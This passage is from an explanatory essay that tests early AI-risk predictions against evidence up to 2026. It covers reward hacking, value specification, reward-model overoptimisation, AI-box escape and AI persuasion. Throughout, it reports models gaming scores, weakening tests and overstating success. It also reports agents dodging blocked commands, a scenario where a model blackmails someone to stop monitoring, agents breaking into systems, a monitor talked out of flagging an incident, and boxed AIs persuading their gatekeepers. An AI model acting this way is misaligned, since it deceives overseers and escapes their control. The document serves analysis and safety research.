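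These tasks had unusually high rates of cheating, however. METR detected reward hacking in only 0.7% of o3's runs on a larger set of tasks, but in every run on one research task. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the entire scoring function, or because they were harder. A rate means little unless we know how easy it was to cheat, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against pooling rates from different studies for this sort of reason.

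*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, o3 was supposed to search a large log file for certain entries, but it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them instead. The rate of shortcut-taking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged. The rate of shortcut use rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude's increase is too small to be reliable by itself. In longer jobs, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first where a hidden test checked the work and the model could not check it beforehand.

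Training also seems to matter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model, but the developers trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mostly on examples. V3's rate was only 0.6%. The two differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, and the rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%.

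Five of their eight test settings did not involve programming. In one, a model sorted a user's email and could hide a message recommending a better email assistant. In another, a model short of its sales quota could record invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the rate by an average of 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the training consists of programming.

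The rates can be much higher on long, difficult tasks. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long software tasks could get, in human working time, before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

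Reward hacking also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites Transluce's analysis of real programming sessions, in some of which models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. A less harmful example arose when OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The program that rated its answers gave higher scores to ones that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them.

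This evidence doesn't establish that more capable models game their goals more. Even Rogero, who works at MIRI, calls the results mixed. Two of the studies he cites found that more capable models generally cheat more, though one found an exception for OpenAI's GPT models and the other for Claude. A third found that more capable models cheat less.

### Can people notice it and correct it?

In the story of the burning building, each correction to the wish leads to another disaster. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models had a similar problem. According to Rogero, when they blocked certain commands for getting information from GitHub, a website for sharing code, their AI agents tried to get around this with other commands.

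But corrections often work much better than this. Thaman protected the files used in scoring, tightened the checks and restricted what the models could read. The average rate of reward hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to avoid the particular trick available in each setting. This almost eliminated cheating in the sales setting but reduced it only slightly in the programming ones. The researchers point out that a real developer wouldn't know every possible trick and so couldn't write such precise instructions. Yudkowsky makes a very similar complaint about patching wishes, although in his story the patches achieve nothing.

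A developer might also try to punish cheating during training. METR warns that punishing only the cheating a monitor catches would encourage models to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and reports that OpenAI saw this happen in some cases. METR thinks it would be safer to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fix them.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that training OpenAI's open models on one set of exploits made them more likely to use exploits they hadn't been trained on, whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

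Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, looked for emergent misalignment, a more worrying kind of spread. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on programming problems with incorrect tests until it cheated almost every time. They then put it in invented situations where it could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague. It behaved worse than versions that had never learned to cheat, although researchers using other models have sometimes found little or no spread.

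One counterintuitive countermeasure is to say in the training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that hadn't, presumably because it was no longer learning to do something it had been told was wrong. However, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, warn that common fixes can leave misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts.

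Jose and Stastny also tried first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents to teach it that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never been trained on the documents. So developers may not learn much about how further training will affect a model by asking it what it thinks of reward hacking.

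Most of the known cheating has been fairly easy to notice. In 2025 METR called it relatively benign, because the models described their strategies openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. In Thaman's tests, models that showed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cases, but someone relying on that reasoning would have missed the rest. In at least one serious lapse, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before a crash revealed it, shortly before agents from the company broke into Hugging Face.

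### The butler and the genie

Most people who use a language model give it vague or badly worded requests, and it usually does what they meant. But *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 web essay that retells the story of the burning building, said that a mind that hadn't evolved alongside humans "wouldn't know what not to do", so a cake recipe would need endless warnings against squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. It said an Outcome Pump was a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a "super-butler".

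The essay was wrong on this point. Today's language models recognize that squid doesn't belong in a cake, and in everyday use they are far more like the butler. Matthew Barnett has argued that this undermines what MIRI believed about how hard it is to get human values into a usable form.

Yudkowsky's own version is harder to dismiss, since he says his essay was about what a machine would have to want, not what it could understand. The o3 results are good evidence that a machine can understand a goal without wanting it, because the model could identify the user's intention and still act against it. Rogero also cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed.

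A critic can answer that o3 behaved this way in an artificial competition for points. People make ordinary requests of language models all day and mostly get what they intended, whereas no wish is safe with an unsafe genie. In the office jobs described by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took shortcuts only about one time in twenty when given the opportunity. Current models may have learned human preferences well enough for most purposes, and one kind of training may have added a tendency to pursue high scores.

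Defenders of the early writers reply that the claim was about much stronger optimisers. The first lines of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay set aside genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent, so the defenders didn't add this limit later. The warehouse example also shows why good behaviour from a weak system may be poor evidence about a strong one.

But "stronger" is ambiguous. The evidence mostly supports the early writers if it means that developers have trained a system harder to get a high score, since reinforcement learning seems to increase reward hacking. It doesn't clearly support them if "stronger" means more capable in general. Claude Opus 4.5 completed more of Thaman's tasks than DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, without being caught cheating on the standard versions. A developer can apparently make a model more capable without making it cheat more, at least within the range that anyone has tested.

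### Scoring the three predictions

The early writers were right that systems would satisfy stated goals in unintended ways. This is weak evidence of unusual foresight because, as Russell said, it is essentially the old story of King Midas or the sorcerer's apprentice. They deserve more credit for expecting the problem to persist in machines that understood what people meant, although some of their popular writing predicted machines that understood much less.

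They were partly right that systems would often follow stated goals in unintended ways. Reward hacking is common when a task is hard, the scoring is easy to exploit and developers have trained the model heavily on scores. It is much less common in ordinary requests, which are the closest most people come to making a wish. Anyone who expected every capable system to behave like the Outcome Pump was wrong about current systems.

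The prediction of catastrophe hasn't come true, and nobody has tested it on the kind of system it was about. METR said in June 2026 that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. People have so far detected most reward hacking and reduced it, but haven't eliminated it. They have not had to do this with a system whose work they couldn't evaluate or whose actions they couldn't reverse.

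Future evidence may be hard to interpret, too. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of reward hacking would therefore count against the early writers only if researchers could show that the models were not just hiding it.

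## Were they right that human concepts would be hard to teach?

If the warehouse robot could learn from examples what the company cared about, the company wouldn't have to list everything. Bill Hibbard's plan to teach machines to recognise human happiness had the same appeal, and Yudkowsky wrote *Magical Categories* to explain why it would fail.

### Smiles and smiley faces

Yudkowsky objected that Hibbard's machines would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise facial expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces.

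In the essay, Yudkowsky answered with a toy example. A machine sees three smiles labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". Later, as a superintelligence, it comes across galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces for the first time. A rule that counts the smiley faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them both fit the training examples perfectly. People prefer the second rule because they know what they want the machine to do. For a different task, such as sorting paintings, they would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is made of paint.

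Moral categories looked even harder to teach. Yudkowsky used the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't help a machine decide whether switching off her life support was murder. The Greeks had no such technology, so the question never affected how they told the living from the dead. He concluded that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data could fully convey a category like "good".

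The essay also argues that even a machine that had learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile would be a disaster once it was powerful enough to manufacture smiles. The machine would be pursuing the concept Hibbard intended, but he would have given it the wrong goal.

The general version of this worry is the complexity-of-value thesis. According to *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, any simple goal that someone thinks is all an AI needs is "almost certainly wrong". Complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce a full description of what people want. In the same entry, Yudkowsky limited the thesis to an AI that has to do the right thing without looking at humans any further. Language models show that nobody has to write the description by hand, but they don't refute the thesis, since they contain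 billions of learned numbers and draw on an enormous amount of human writing.

MIRI had already concluded that machines would need to learn values. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a superintelligence assigned to cure cancer that might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. He discussed how a system could learn what to value from labelled examples, and what could go wrong. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the paper as the last of six describing its research agenda. In another agenda, Taylor (2016) named "specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two major technical obstacles.

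Some sympathetic readers had doubts. The essay *but exactly how complex and fragile* points out that in the usual illustrations, someone defines a good future but forgets something like boredom or consciousness. People could probably do better than that.

Before scoring any of this, it helps to separate four abilities that a machine might have.

- Knowing: it can predict what people would value or condemn.
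- Stating: when people ask, it gives them judgements that they can use.
- Acting: it behaves in line with those judgements.
- Acting under strong optimisation: it still does so when it, or someone trying to exploit it, searches very hard for an option that scores well.

### Barnett's argument

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett started a long debate about the second of these with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023). He reasoned roughly as follows.

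1. MIRI's researchers used to think that two things would be hard: obtaining a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and getting an AI to care about that function. The first is value identification.
2. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions, and it usually does what people mean when they give it instructions.
3. People can ask GPT-4, or a successor, how good an outcome is and use the answer as a rough version of the function.
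4. Value identification is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers said, and they should be somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

He thought MIRI had underestimated how readily AIs would share their understanding of human values. GPT-4 will give its judgement to anyone who asks, whereas a system that merely understands people might lie to them or say nothing. He said explicitly that he was not accusing MIRI of expecting AIs to lack this understanding, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

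### What MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it preferred. The complexity of human wishes mattered because the superintelligence's preferences had to contain all of it, and getting even something simple into them was already difficult. He compared better predictions of human judgement to smoother ball bearings for someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett replied that he had taken care not to make the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

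Soares had trouble seeing why GPT-4's moral answers should matter. For him, the hard part of specifying values had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", not knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre. He thought ordinary humans couldn't single out such concepts directly either, though careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the AI at whatever humanity would decide after enough thought. He estimated that choosing a target made up less than a fifth of the alignment problem.

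Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, pointed out that a program could just as easily telephone a random person and ask what was good. Nobody thinks this would solve alignment, so why should asking GPT-4 help? One commenter answered that a person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a system could consult a built-in language model at every step. This is an advantage only if the system acts on the advice.

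Bensinger also gave a reason to expect that an AI could understand what its developers want without wanting it too. If an AI has false beliefs, reality "bites back", because its predictions fail, and the same bad reasoning will probably cause trouble in other subjects too. Wrong preferences don't cause failures like this. For example, developers might want an AI to maximise the number of diamonds, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, it will make diamonds throughout training, and the developers won't notice that it wants something else.

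Another commenter objected that training works against whatever the developers choose to penalise. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct just as it penalises false beliefs. The objection holds for preferences that show up in behaviour during training, but it doesn't address the AI that makes diamonds for the wrong reason.

Someone else restated the disagreement in terms of information, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. If human values take a huge amount of information to describe, an AI is very unlikely to end up with them by chance. But the instruction "ask GPT what's good" is short, so it may be much easier to get an AI to adopt human values than it seemed.

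Another commenter replied that the length of the right goal's description matters only in comparison with those of the wrong goals. Suppose every extra bit needed to specify a goal makes training half as likely to produce it. If the right goal takes 30 bits and a harmful one takes 20, the harmful one is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. A model that understands the world better might need 10 fewer bits for each, which leaves the odds unchanged. If it needed 15 fewer bits for the right goal and only 5 fewer for the harmful one, they would become equally likely. So Barnett's evidence is good news for the problem of caring only if learning from human writing reduces the bits needed to specify human values by more than it does for the alternatives. That is plausible, but GPT-4's sensible answers don't establish it.

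### What the old texts support

Soares defended himself by quoting the abstract of his value-learning paper, where he warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". That sentence comes from a later version. In the abstract that MIRI published in January 2015, he warned instead that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which sounds more like Barnett's account. But he had already made his point in the 2015 introduction, where he wrote that understanding human intentions wasn't sufficient and that designers must also build the system to pursue them. His analogy was that people know why natural selection made sex pleasurable but don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

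Barnett relied partly on Yudkowsky's Stanford lecture, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016). In its abstract, Yudkowsky asked whether people who could "formally specify the preferences" of a very powerful agent could get it to move one strawberry safely onto a plate. The question strongly supports Barnett because it assumes that people can already choose what the agent wants and treats the choice itself as difficult. Soares likewise said in his 2017 talk that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's choices to the result.

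*Magical Categories* supports both sides. Its line about communication is hard to reconcile with the idea that making an AI care was always the whole difficulty. But in a 2008 exchange in the comments with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, Yudkowsky wrote that even an unfriendly AI would naturally form the category of things some humans approve of. He thought it would model human moral reasoning very accurately in order to manipulate people, but would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts and had long enough to think.

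That standard explains part of the disagreement. One commenter suggested that Barnett meant the values people express when asked, while MIRI's researchers meant what humanity would want after ideal reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Barnett made the good point that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with an AI that could only carry out limited tasks, and had still called that "insanely difficult", even though it would need a much less complete account of human values.

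Barnett was right that MIRI's researchers had publicly treated specification as a serious problem of its own, and the researchers were right that they had distinguished understanding from motivation long before GPT-4. A year later, Barnett admitted that he had worded the post carelessly but stood by its content. One reviewer of the post thought that everyone in the community, not just MIRI, had changed their minds since 2007 and that some had forgotten doing so. This would be ordinary hindsight bias, and it's a good reason to trust the dated texts over people's memories of what they meant.

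### Language came early

Bensinger did concede that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it matched humans in general scientific ability. Years earlier, when someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", Yudkowsky had replied "Well said". One of his defenders also accepted that he, like most people, was surprised by how well the AIs of 2022 had picked up complicated human concepts.

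A critic using the name gallabytes thought that this changed a major part of the problem. If machines come to understand people before they are superintelligent, rather than only afterward, developers can use that understanding to help build them safely, for instance by having systems reason in words that people can read. Bensinger agreed that language models opened up some new research directions, one of which MIRI had tried itself, but he didn't think they were a breakthrough on the problem. He asked how, specifically, they would help.

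In December 2022, Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a language model compares possible answers against a short list of written principles and its verdicts form part of the training reward. This is surprisingly close to Hibbard's plan, with the learned concept of "harmless" replacing happy faces. The method has helped make ordinary assistants better behaved, but it doesn't answer Bensinger's deeper objection, because a system could still learn to earn good verdicts without caring about the principles.

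### Knowing: have models learned human concepts?

AI models have learned a great deal about ordinary concepts. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly gave models three objects from a set of 1,854 and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers, they worked out 66 underlying dimensions that the models seemed to use, though nobody had programmed them in. People could make sense of most of these dimensions, such as whether an object was an animal or food.

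Legg had expected something like this. In his 2008 comment under *Magical Categories*, he suggested that forming reliable, deep abstractions might be the key to intelligence, and that a system good at this would learn more about a smile than what it looks like.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, later developed a more precise version, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but almost none of the detail about them affects anything far away. Predicting the gas's effect on its surroundings therefore takes only a few summaries, such as its temperature and pressure, and the same summaries would be useful to any good predictor, human or machine. If trees, people and perhaps even values are like this, very different learners should converge on similar concepts, and *Magical Categories* was wrong to give so much weight to the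 number of possible concepts.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. They gave pictures to vision models and captions for the same pictures to language models, then compared which items each model represented as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, although the two were trained on different kinds of data. But the score only reached about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the researchers weren't sure whether to call this strong. Humans also selected the training data, so some of the match may reflect their choices rather than the structure of the world.

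Values are a harder case than gases or trees. Yudkowsky called "smile", as Hibbard used it, an unnatural category, because its boundaries depend on everything else people care about. Wentworth didn't think his own hypothesis settled the matter, and he said Barnett had basically not understood MIRI's argument.

For familiar cases, though, the counting argument was a poor guide to what machines would learn. Readers who concluded from *Magical Categories* that only a superintelligence would learn ordinary human categories were wrong. Yudkowsky explicitly forecast that a superintelligence would know what people approve of, and that looks more likely than ever.

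### Stating: can people get a usable answer?

Barnett's case is strongest on this question. Anyone can now ask a language model whether a plan is cruel and get an answer most people would find reasonable. No machine could give such an answer in 2008. In everyday matters, value identification has turned out to be much easier than the early texts suggested.

Language models' moral answers are less steady than they look. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded a question without changing the choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar weakness in philosophers, but a function meant to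 guide a powerful machine shouldn't depend on how someone words the question.

It is also hard to tell how models would handle a dilemma as new as Schiavo's was, because their training text includes decades of argument about most of the cases anyone thinks to ask about. To avoid this problem, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with indirect answers like coherent extrapolated volition by itself. He didn't expect the next models to manage it. Success would show moral originality, but failure wouldn't refute Barnett's claim about ordinary human judgement, because most people would fail the same test.

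### Acting: do stated values predict conduct?

Models don't always act on the values they recognise or profess. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's tasks despite recognising that users didn't want it to, and the beliefs that Jose and Stastny's model professed were a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues asked models how far they agreed with various values and then had them choose between actions. How well the models' choices matched their stated values varied a lot between situations and between models.

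These results support MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, but they don't show that models never care. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them, given how little people understood about its motives. Vojta Kovarik, who largely agreed with MIRI, thought that current models did care about people's preferences and that the problem had always been to make powerful systems care robustly. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

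A 2025 finding suggests that good conduct may be easier to teach than the early writers feared, and also easier to lose. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. OpenAI researchers later traced this kind of effect to a few internal patterns, including one associated with villainous characters, and found that a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour.

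Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted the result and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. This result suggested that the model had learned many good things, including writing secure code, as a bundle rather than separately. If that is generally true, developers may not need to convey every detail of human values to a system that already groups them. But a narrow mistake in training could then damage the whole bundle at once.

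In ordinary use, models mostly act on the values they state, which is better than one would expect from *Magical Categories*. MIRI's researchers were still right that good answers don't guarantee good conduct. How often a model gives good answers but behaves badly depends heavily on its training and on how much it can gain by taking a shortcut.

### Acting under strong optimisation

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who doubts some of the standard arguments for catastrophe, has used human faces to argue against the idea that complex concepts are fragile. A face is complicated, and a picture of one without a nose would look horrible, but image generators rarely leave out the nose. Soares answered that he would be impressed when the image that the machine scored as the most face-like possible also looked human.

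Asking a machine for a typical face gives a different result from asking for the highest-scoring one. As one commenter pointed out, an image generator's most typical output is a normal face. But a program that searches all possible images for the one a face recogniser scores highest tends to find something strange that exploits the recogniser's mistakes. The recogniser's concept of a face is good enough for producing typical examples but not good enough to maximise. Ronny Fernandez added that people can recognise a bad face immediately but are much worse at recognising a bad future, so they might not notice when a machine's concept of a good future had failed.

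Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which appeared in 2022. Asking people for enough judgements would have been too expensive, so one large model played the part of human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, had a language model write many answers to each question, and picked the one that an imitator liked best. The true quality of the chosen answers followed the curve

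R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants that depend on the imitator. At first, choosing more carefully gives better answers. Past a certain point, the imitator's score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

If α were 1 and β were ¼, true quality would peak when the imitator was used to choose the best of about 150 answers. With about 24 million answers to choose from, quality would fall back to its starting level. These constants are invented, but Gao and his colleagues found the same shape, and reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Imitators that were larger or trained on more data held up better, so a better-learned concept can withstand more pressure. Nobody knows whether concepts will improve faster than the pressure on them grows.

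A more dramatic failure occurred in the game of Go. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. Their program won over 97% of its games, mainly by luring KataGo into forming a circular group of stones that it wrongly treated as safe. The program plays badly against ordinary amateurs, but an amateur who learned its trick beat KataGo with it too. KataGo had learned what a safe group was from millions of games, but hardly any of them contained a group like this one.

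This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's molecular smiley face, the part of *Magical Categories* that has held up best. A learned concept can match or surpass human judgement on every case that normally comes up and still fail on one that someone has searched for. The experiments support the weak claim that strong optimisation can break a well-learned concept, but not the strong claim that it very likely will break a machine's concept of human values badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Better imitators held up better in Gao's tests, and a developer can stop the search before quality starts to fall, if someone can still tell when that happens.

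## Were they right that a confined AI would get out?

A developer who doubts that a machine has learned the right concepts could isolate it from the world until someone has checked. Many people who heard the early warnings suggested this approach, which is usually called boxing.

### A game with secret transcripts

Yudkowsky introduced his AI-box game with an imaginary conversation. One person proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other answers that a machine much more intelligent than people would talk them into releasing it, however good the box is, because "Humans are not secure." The first person can't imagine any words that would persuade them, so the second offers to test this by playing the AI.

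Yudkowsky named his first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, in a mailing list announcement, *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002). Each exchanged private typed messages with him for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept him in, but both let him out.

He wrote down the full rules only after the second game, though he said he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper can argue, drop out of character or keep refusing, but must keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

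Yudkowsky kept the winning argument secret because he thought people who read it would say it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy also means nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would work on a real guard or to something that works only in a game, where opening the box costs $10 and harms no one. One reader called the experiment ridiculous and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, even about following the rules. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) that the gatekeeper had the final say on whether anyone had broken them. That addresses cheating, but it doesn't show why the gatekeepers gave in.

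The full record, three wins in five games, is also less impressive than the first three games suggest. In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky wrote that people later offered him stakes of thousands of dollars, and that he won one of those games and lost the next two. If the games were independent and he had the same chance of winning each, that chance could plausibly be anything from about 15% to 95%.

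Other people playing the AI have got out too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and argued that getting out was "ridiculously easy". *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is an account by a gatekeeper who lost. People probably write about surprising games more often than about games in which the gatekeeper refused for two hours, so these accounts may overstate how often the AI gets out.

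Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They do weaken anyone's claim that they have no chance of being persuaded, since people who said much the same have lost. But they are little help in predicting how well a real guard would do.

Real guards also work in organisations. In a forum thread called *The AI Box Experiment*, a user named Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample. Prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, but few get out that way, because prisons check their jailers' decisions and punish disloyal jailers. The standard game leaves out these safeguards by giving one gatekeeper sole power to release the AI.

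Yudkowsky suggested committees of gatekeepers as a variant but didn't have time to try them. Adding gatekeepers would make the box safer only if no single gatekeeper could open it. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, and the gatekeepers decide independently. If three gatekeepers must all agree to open the box, the AI's chance of getting out is 0.6³, or about 22%. If any one of the three can open it, the chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

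### Simulated worlds and oracles

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more ambitious proposal in a 2009 talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of the talk, he suggested proceeding slowly and creating AI inside simulated worlds, with no way out and no information coming in. He thought this was both the safest and the most plausible route.

By 2010 Chalmers had decided that a completely leakproof world was unattainable. His reasoning went roughly like this.

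1. An AI is of no use to people unless it affects them somehow, and they must at least be able to observe it.
2. Observing it lets information out.
3. Somebody will have the power to give it more access. A superintelligence that understood that person's psychology could work out what to say or do to get it.
4. People would therefore have to keep information about themselves from getting in.
5. The simulated world would still contain clues, because people designed it.

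He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems, which he thought were more likely to stay confined. His step 3 rests on the same intuition as Yudkowsky's game, which he cited in support.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", a confined AI that does nothing except answer questions. They reviewed ways to control it, including physical isolation, limits on what it can learn, and resetting it between questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because its answers can influence the person who reads them.

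In the same year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy connected boxing to the problem of stopping a program from leaking information to anyone but its user, which Butler Lampson had described in 1973. So part of the case for pessimism came from computer security, where people did have experience of barriers failing.

"A confined AI would get out" combines four claims that need separate evidence:

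- People would let the AI out because it persuaded them to.
- It would get past technical barriers.
- Developers would try to confine it in the first place.
- The escape would be deliberate and decisive, meaning that the AI wanted to be free and that people couldn't reverse what it did.

### How persuasive are AI models?

Researchers can now measure how persuasive real AI systems are. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without those details, it did about as well as a human.

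*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reports a test that is closer to the box game, because the people being persuaded could lose money. The 1,242 participants included people who took a quiz for cash while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. The quiz takers went along with Claude about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60% of the time.

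The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a larger effect than making the model bigger. The more persuasive models also made more false claims.

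These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but far from irresistible. None of the participants had a duty to resist or knew that giving in might be dangerous, so a trained guard would presumably resist better. Hackenburg's result is also weak evidence against the idea that persuasive power comes automatically with intelligence. But nobody has tested the claim about a superintelligence, and we can't infer how persuasive one would be from an advantage of eight percentage points over humans.

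There has been one attempt to get past a real gatekeeper. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes how an AI agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

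Yudkowsky warned about human guards, but developers increasingly use AI models as guards too, and AI models may be easier to persuade than people. During the break-in at Hugging Face, one agent had decided it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but it carried on after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anthropic later found that one of its automated monitors would have missed a serious incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

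### Did developers use a box?

Developers haven't tried to confine their AI products, though much of the early debate assumed they would at least try to confine a powerful AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and nine days later announced plug-ins for ChatGPT, including one that could browse the web. In October 2024 Anthropic let customers try a version of Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. The companies openly gave their models these abilities because customers find a model more useful when it can look things up and carry out tasks.

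Chalmers's rule about keeping information out of a confined AI was broken even earlier, during training, because language models learn from human writing. He had worried that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model human psychology.

A few people foresaw that developers might not keep AI confined. Chalmers noted that commercial and military competition might lead them to ignore constraints on AI, and a sceptical reader of his proposal objected that nobody would keep useful machines isolated for long. But most of the effort went into whether a box would hold, rather than whether anyone would use one. This mistake weakens the sceptics' case more than their opponents', because the sceptics relied on the box as a reason not to worry, while Yudkowsky and his allies assumed it only for the sake of argument.

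Developers still try to isolate models during some tests, especially tests of hacking ability. They often switch off other safeguards for these tests to see what a model can really do.

### What happened in 2026

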